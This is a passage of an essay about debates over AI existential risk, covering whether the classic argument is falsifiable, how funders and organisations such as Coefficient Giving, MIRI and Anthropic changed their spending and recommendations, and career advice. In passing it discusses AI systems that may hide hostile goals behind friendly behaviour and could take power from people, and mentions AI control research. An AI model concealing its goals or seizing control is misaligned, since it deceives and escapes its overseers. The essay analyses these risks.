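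Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, failed to predict that capable models would be easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with both facts all along. Lakatos made the same complaint about the Marxists. Barnett and colleagues also compared suspecting that friendly AI systems are hiding hostile goals to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. It is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

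Their essay calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also says that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that observation counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. The more defensible charge is that the theory's supporters respond to contrary evidence by reinterpreting their earlier claims.

The rules of probability limit such reinterpretation. If bad behaviour by an AI model is evidence of wrong goals, good behaviour must be at least weak evidence against them. Suppose a model with wrong goals has a 30 per cent chance of misbehaving noticeably in some test, and a model with acceptable goals has a 10 per cent chance. Misbehaviour then triples the odds that the goals are wrong, and good behaviour cuts those odds by about 22 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares respect this rule when they say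 that a chatbot's friendliness is not very much evidence, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. They would break it if they treated every lapse as confirmation but gave no weight to years of good behaviour.

One part of their case can't be checked by ordinary testing. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the same methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason to expect such a sharp line. They pointed out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but is nowhere near able to take over the world. They argued that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where people can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Swoboda and colleagues count an objection of this kind, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention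 Argument, among the three most popular arguments against AI existential risk. A reader on LessWrong replied that getting better at aligning weak models does not remove the one critical attempt. Engineers can check whether methods that work on one generation of systems also work on the next, except at the last step, which nobody can check in advance.

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more general version of the charge, targeting the premise that AI is different from every earlier technology. The writer said that whenever a critic appeals to history, believers imagine a future system powerful enough to make the comparison fail. They treat the system as outside any historical sample, assume its intelligence will overcome every practical obstacle, and describe it too vaguely to rule out whatever difference their argument needs. Even with full archives, historians still can't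 agree on what ended slavery or how much the internet has added to economic output, so the writer saw little hope for armchair predictions about a machine nobody has built.

One reader answered that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so than electricity or television had. The reader saw no real alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether AI will take power away from people, and concluded that both sides should be humble. A commenter on the forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues was less conciliatory and objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence may count.

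Another defender compared the dispute to a disagreement about a dog in a burning house. Some people say the fire will die down, some say it will grow and kill the dog, and some say it will grow but somehow spare the dog. A growing fire refutes only the first group. Until the end, neither the pessimists in the second group nor the optimists in the third can make a prediction that separates them from each other. The defender concluded that if the pessimists' theory is untestable against the optimists', the reverse must also be true.

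A critic replied with three theories about the sky: it is green, it is not green, and it may or may not be green. No observation could prove the third wrong, so unfalsifiability can be a fault in a single theory. Both points are sound. Lakatos's own idea of novelty is comparative, as in the fire example, and this explains why the failures of 2025 and 2026 have settled so little between Garfinkel and people who are more worried. The sky example applies to anyone who would treat both coherent and erratic errors, or both friendly and hostile behaviour, as equally good support for their view.

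Another reader said that a claim is not false just because it is hard to check in practice. Such a claim should arouse suspicion when somebody makes it with high confidence. By that standard, the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe needs much less defence than the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos's test gives either bad advice or none. If scientists and funders must abandon degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they may carry on regardless, Feyerabend argued, Lakatos's position differs little from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that his rules were for appraising programmes, not for telling anyone what to do, and that people could persist in a degenerating programme as long as they openly admitted its failures. According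 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never developed a full answer to the dilemma, and it remains an open problem.

In 1974, for example, Peter Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, applied the test to research on differences in IQ scores between groups, with Lakatos's active encouragement. He concluded that the programme explaining these differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987, James Flynn published evidence of very large differences in IQ scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

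Continental drift would have done no better on this test for much of its history. A geologist who applied it in 1945 would have found a theory with few followers and a mechanism that hardly anyone accepted, and could not have known about the magnetic stripes. Drift took 54 years, from 1912 to 1966, to be clearly confirmed, and the delay mainly harmed geology. The case for AI risk could weaken considerably over that length of time if stronger systems turned out to be easy to correct, but if it is right, the catastrophe itself would be the observation that finally settled the matter.

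## The same priority with different recommendations

When people's reasons guide what they do, a change of reasons usually changes some of their recommendations. A doctor who discovers that a patient has a clot in the lung rather than a heart attack may treat the patient just as urgently, but she should change the treatment. If the recommendations stay the same and only the stated reasons change, those reasons may not be guiding the recommendations. For example, a town council that wanted a bridge all along will build the same one whatever reason it gives.

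This test is imperfect because some actions make sense for many reasons. The doctor's patient needs a hospital bed with either diagnosis. People also change their plans when a remedy fails, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed. Choices are therefore most informative when different accounts of AI risk lead to conflicting recommendations.

### What each danger calls for

In the classic argument, engineers can't learn from small accidents, so researchers have to solve the alignment problem in theory before anyone builds the dangerous system. It also matters a great deal who builds it first, which is a reason to help a careful project stay ahead. Theoretical work still gets funding. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for research in fields such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5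 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI's contribution in February 2026 brought the fund's total to more than £27 million. OpenAI said it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale.

Someone who expects prosaic AI, in which the dangerous systems are larger versions of current models, has more reason to experiment on those models. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, used to think that technical safety research lacked promising directions, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that by early 2025 better models had made such experiments more productive, so the main shortages were money and talent. The organisation invited proposals, and its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

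Misuse calls for restricting who can use the most capable systems, and for testing before release whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Many defences against misuse don't involve AI. Coefficient Giving's plan for preventing engineered pandemics consists of protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that limit the spread of disease, detectors that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Governments can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI #196*) noted in November 2026 that the United States had a national policy for this screening. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, but would do little about AI systems that gain influence by making themselves indispensable.

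Structural risk calls for treaties and slower competition, because restraint by one company or country doesn't relieve the pressure on the others. A breakthrough in alignment wouldn't be enough, since an AI system that followed its owners' instructions to find a rival's hidden submarines would still weaken nuclear deterrence.

Restricting access can also make another danger worse. If only a government and a few companies can use the best systems, terrorists can't use them, but the people best placed to stage an AI-assisted coup can. Someone who worries mainly about coups will want wider access, or at least want outsiders to be able to inspect what those with access are doing.

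Individual researchers face the same choice. In his comments on *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Rohin Shah wrote that knowing which risks people care about "strongly influences what work we should do". He added that his own research didn't really address the risks unrelated to alignment. He could comfortably admit this because those risks weren't his reason for doing the work. A researcher who now worried mainly about war but continued the same alignment experiments would need to explain why they were still worth doing.

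### Whether to help a careful developer lead

The classic argument and the structural risk argument conflict most sharply over whether to support a careful AI company. In an invented example, two companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company wins and 50 per cent if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 30 per cent. If donors and talented researchers help the careful company and raise its chance of winning to 70 per cent, the overall risk falls to 22 per cent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50).

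But the careless company may respond by cutting its safety tests, and the careful one may cut some of its own to keep its lead. If this adds 10 percentage points to the risk from each company, the total becomes 32 per cent, slightly higher than it was without the help. The help lowers the total only if the faster race adds fewer than 8 points to each company's risk. An agreement that gave both companies time to halve their original risks would bring the total to 15 per cent without changing who was likely to win.

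Someone who expects one system to leap ahead will care most about who wins, while someone who expects years of competition between similar systems will care more about how the competitors react to each other. Someone who fears coups would see a large lead as a danger in itself, even if the leader's AI is perfectly obedient.

Some early funding fits the strategy of backing careful developers. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Both companies emphasised safety at the time. By late 2025 Tuna was stressing the "immense competitive pressure" to advance AI quickly, and said that managing the risks would require coordination across companies and countries. That advice fits a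 concern about structural risk. But the couple still fund technical research, and they may have wanted both coordination and technical research from the start.

The dispute became public in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, more than 1,000 people signed a statement accusing the company of racing towards superintelligence while cultivating an image of responsibility. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, which gives the signatories' case, says that Anthropic had pushed AI systems to improve AI faster than any other company had, and had told investors that this was "strengthening our leadership position". Supporters of the careful-leader strategy think the company exists to strengthen its lead, but critics worried about competition take the quote as evidence that the strategy has fed the race.

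The Center for AI Safety led the statement, so its account is partisan. The Center also claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the sole funders of work on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's spending. Neither side can easily show what would have happened without Anthropic. Its rivals might have moved more slowly, or a less careful company might now be in front.

### Where the money went

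In London in 2018, Garfinkel said that about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk. The organisation has since greatly increased that spending. The table gives the latest figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
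| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by about September |

Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI received about a third of the total. Garfinkel didn't say whether he was counting grants or dollars, but that difference couldn't explain such a large increase. In March 2026 the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year. The organisation then committed $352 million to AI in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

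It gives several reasons for the increase. Its leaders think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they cite faster progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software, and the revenue of AI companies. They expect other donors to bring new money into the field, and want organisations to be large enough to use it well. Better models have also made experiments more worthwhile. Someone could accept all these beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive and what money can achieve without changing their mind about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

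Berger's own history fits this explanation. He worked mainly on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it continued. By March 2026, he thought that people who had predicted the early arrival of advanced AI had been much more accurate than he had. His priorities changed as he watched the technology, as one would hope if his reasons guide him. However, the evidence he cites is about the speed of progress and does little to show whether advanced AI will be misaligned.

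Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover nearly every account of the danger. The largest, $160 million, is nearly as much as its AI grants totalled in 2024. It supports Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous alignment research. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on "AI control" (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving has also hired someone to lead its work on AI policy in Washington.

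Berger's letter says that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that looks useful in many possible futures. That may be sensible when nobody knows which danger is greatest, but it makes the test harder to apply. If a funder supports mathematics, experiments, policy and biosecurity at once, an observer can't tell which argument persuaded it. Spending on AI and on biosecurity both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the totals don't show a shift from alignment towards misuse either.

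The proposals a funder rejects might be more revealing. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. If it published its reasons, outsiders could see whether it rejects a project because it thinks the danger is too unlikely, the remedy won't work, or the applicants aren't good enough.

Berger thinks there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on, say, how AI labour could help with AI safety and a plan for funding that work. This may partly explain why arguments and grants don't change together. A general account of the danger doesn't settle which organisation to fund, how fast it can grow or who could run it, and much of a grant-maker's work is answering those questions.

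### From research to policy

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, changed its recommendations more than its reasons. For years it worked mainly on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and keep its goals, which makes sense if researchers get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligent system. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI staff then wrote the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called for an international halt in their 2025 book.

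This is almost the opposite of justification drift, because the founders had mostly kept the classic argument. They still thought that someone had to solve the problem before anyone built superintelligence, but they had given up on doing so at the current pace. Their advice followed from that argument and a new estimate of how well one remedy would work. A critic who judged them only by whether their reasons had changed would miss how much they had conceded by no longer relying on the kind of research they had spent years promoting.

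People who agree about the danger can also disagree about the remedy. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on LessWrong, divides the community into people who would build superintelligence as safely as possible and people who don't want anyone to build it. One commenter from the second camp wanted to tell members of the first plainly that their plan would kill everyone, but didn't think they were immoral. Both camps worry about misaligned AI, but they disagree about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe and whether anyone could enforce a halt.

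In 2026 calls to slow down spread well beyond MIRI. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to ask companies to admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and work towards global cooperation. An agreement between competitors to slow down may break American antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow exemption, and that a lawsuit had already accused four companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In the accord, which President Trump published on 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, outside assessments and regular meetings about safety. According to the newsletter, the meetings could be the most important part if the accord served as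 the exemption Amodei had asked for.

Four days later, more than 60 well-known online creators started Team Human, a campaign demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Safety advocates were also spending more on elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political fund that began with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. Less than three weeks before the congressional elections, the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

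By December Amodei had published a second essay, with five elements he thought AI legislation should include. thezvi's *AI #197* also describes OpenAI's proposal to measure the pace of progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies can't agree to slow down unless they can tell how fast each one is progressing. But perplexity is an indirect guide to how much harm a model could do, so an agreement based on it alone could miss a dangerous improvement from another source, such as better training for long tasks.

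Nearly every account of AI risk gives some support to slowing down. Theorists would have longer to solve the alignment problem, experimenters could test more models, governments could prepare for attacks, and states would be under less pressure to race. Gregory Lewis's suspicion of convenient agreement has less force here because extra time helps with almost any problem. But the accounts differ on how to slow down. Someone who accepts the classic argument may fear that a careful company that slows down alone will let a careless one take the lead. Someone worried about misuse might let companies keep training models if they delay releasing them. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship will ask who gets the power to enforce a worldwide halt.

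A more recent dispute is about what to do if alignment succeeds. Even an aligned superintelligence could end up making most decisions, because people who kept decisions for themselves would fall behind those who didn't. thezvi argues that every known way to avoid this "handover" looks worse in some respect, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan even for an aligned one. Here the newer worry about gradually losing influence leads to different advice than the classic story, in which solving alignment removes the main danger. People with the newer worry would still want to know who makes decisions after alignment is solved.

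### Why AI stayed near the top

How much good another person can do on a problem depends on the size of the danger and the share of it that person can remove. Suppose someone cuts her estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while experiments on real models make each additional researcher five times as effective. The value of one more researcher then falls by half, rather than by nine-tenths. If AI risk was by far her top priority at the start, it could easily remain so.

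AI can also stay near the top of a list of priorities if one danger replaces another, or if people come to expect advanced AI sooner. Its rank depends even less on particular reasons when funders support the field in general. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, it mostly supported training programmes and young research centres that were free to explore different approaches. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former scholars work full-time in AI safety and security. Researchers trained this way can move to another danger when the arguments change, so the original grant can still be good even if the argument behind it fails.

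A less flattering possibility is that organisations with staff and donors are slow to abandon their cause. We can't tell from an unchanged rank whether this or another explanation is correct. It would help to know how far the estimates of harm or effectiveness would have to fall before the organisations moved their money elsewhere.

In 2018, Garfinkel defended AI work on the grounds that it was neglected and had plausible routes to influence. That defence doesn't depend on any particular account of the danger. He didn't require high assurance that AI work would improve the very long-term future, because he knew of no cause that offered it. On this view, someone could lose confidence in the classic argument and still reasonably support more work on AI.

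The defence has become weaker as the field has grown. One MATS cohort is now about as large as Garfinkel estimated the whole field to be in 2018. Funding also comes from donors other than Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024.

A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of the resources devoted to a problem produces about the same amount of progress. If so, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total annual spending. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is on course to rise about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. If the whole field grew that fast, an extra dollar would achieve about a sixth of what it did in 2024, unless the danger had become more urgent or funding opportunities had improved. Coefficient Giving thinks both have happened.

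Its supporters can also reply that safety work is still tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on that effort, so even a billion dollars for safety would be less than 1 per cent as much. But this disparity doesn't show that the next safety project will work. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to carry them out, which is better evidence, although a funder isn't an independent judge of its own opportunities.

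The neglect defence was also modest from the beginning. Garfinkel said that how much the movement should bet on AI would depend on the strength of the arguments, most of which nobody had worked out in detail. Plausible routes to influence may justify 5 per cent of a budget, but a third of a budget needs a stronger case. He therefore thought that examining the arguments might be especially valuable, since the results could shape the movement's spending for years.

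A funder can treat AI as one of the most important problems without neglecting others, as Coefficient Giving's donors evidently do. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the organisation's support for global health programmes chosen by the charity evaluator GiveWell would total $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion for additional work on malaria. The $1 billion for 2026 is about as much as the organisation expected to commit to AI that year.

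### Advice to people who already do good work

A person choosing a career can't spread her work across causes the way a foundation spreads its money. In his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel was reluctant to urge such people to leave other good work for AI without better analysis of whether AI matters much more.

The size of the margin matters because most people are better at the work they already do. Suppose a malaria researcher's present work is worth 1 unit a year. AI safety work of the same quality would be worth 10 units if the case for it is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. She should move if she thinks the chance that it's sound is above about 8 per cent. But if she would be only a third as good at AI safety, the chance has to exceed about 29 per cent. If AI safety work of equal quality were also worth only 3 units when the case is sound, hers would be worth 1, so she would gain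 nothing by moving even if she were certain the case was sound.

These invented numbers illustrate how Garfinkel could support the field and still hesitate to recruit for it. A new graduate who is equally suited to several careers gives up little by choosing AI. An experienced malaria researcher gives up skills that took years to acquire, and if the move is a mistake, other people may be harmed because her old work goes undone.

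80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on helping people deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its main reason was that AGI might arrive by about 2030. It kept its existing advice on other problems online. AI's rank had not changed in nine years, but the advice became much more concentrated when the organisation expected AGI sooner.

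A short deadline can count against retraining, even though it makes the work more urgent. If a biologist needs four years to become useful in AI safety and the decisive period ends in three, she should stay where she is or look for AI work that uses her present skills. For example, she could help prepare for engineered pandemics, where the fear of AI misuse makes her training more valuable. Advisers therefore need to know which danger they are trying to reduce before telling her whether to change fields.

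### Why people should state their actual motive

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski wanted people to say which argument actually persuades them, because this would help in judging the case, choosing strategies and avoiding misunderstandings with outsiders. Shah's summary adds that people deciding how much money AI risk should get need this information.

A researcher whose concern about AI rests on fears about war has little reason to reconsider when a critic refutes the classic argument. But if she continues to cite that argument in public, the critic will spend his time attacking something she doesn't rely on, and may conclude that nothing could change her mind. Donors also need to know which reasons people rely on. If ten organisations tell a foundation that AI is dangerous, and all ten rely on the same doubtful premise, the foundation should be more cautious about accepting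 the claim than if they had ten good reasons between them.

Colleagues can also work against each other without noticing. One may support a careful company because he thinks the winner of the AI race will decide everything, while another campaigns for a treaty because she thinks competition is the main danger. Both describe their work as reducing AI risk, but he may be speeding up the race she is trying to slow. Once they have stated their reasons, they can argue about how rivals respond to a leader.

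A misunderstanding can make outsiders lose trust in advocates. A legislator who has heard mainly about biological weapons may vote to restrict access to dangerous models. If the same advocates later ask for a worldwide halt because they have always feared a takeover by misaligned AI, the legislator may reasonably feel misled, even if each argument was sound.

In answer to a question after his London talk, Garfinkel recommended asking many people who worry about AI which reasons they find compelling. He had begun doing this and found that the reasons varied a good deal. Many had an argument they wanted to publish but had never written down.
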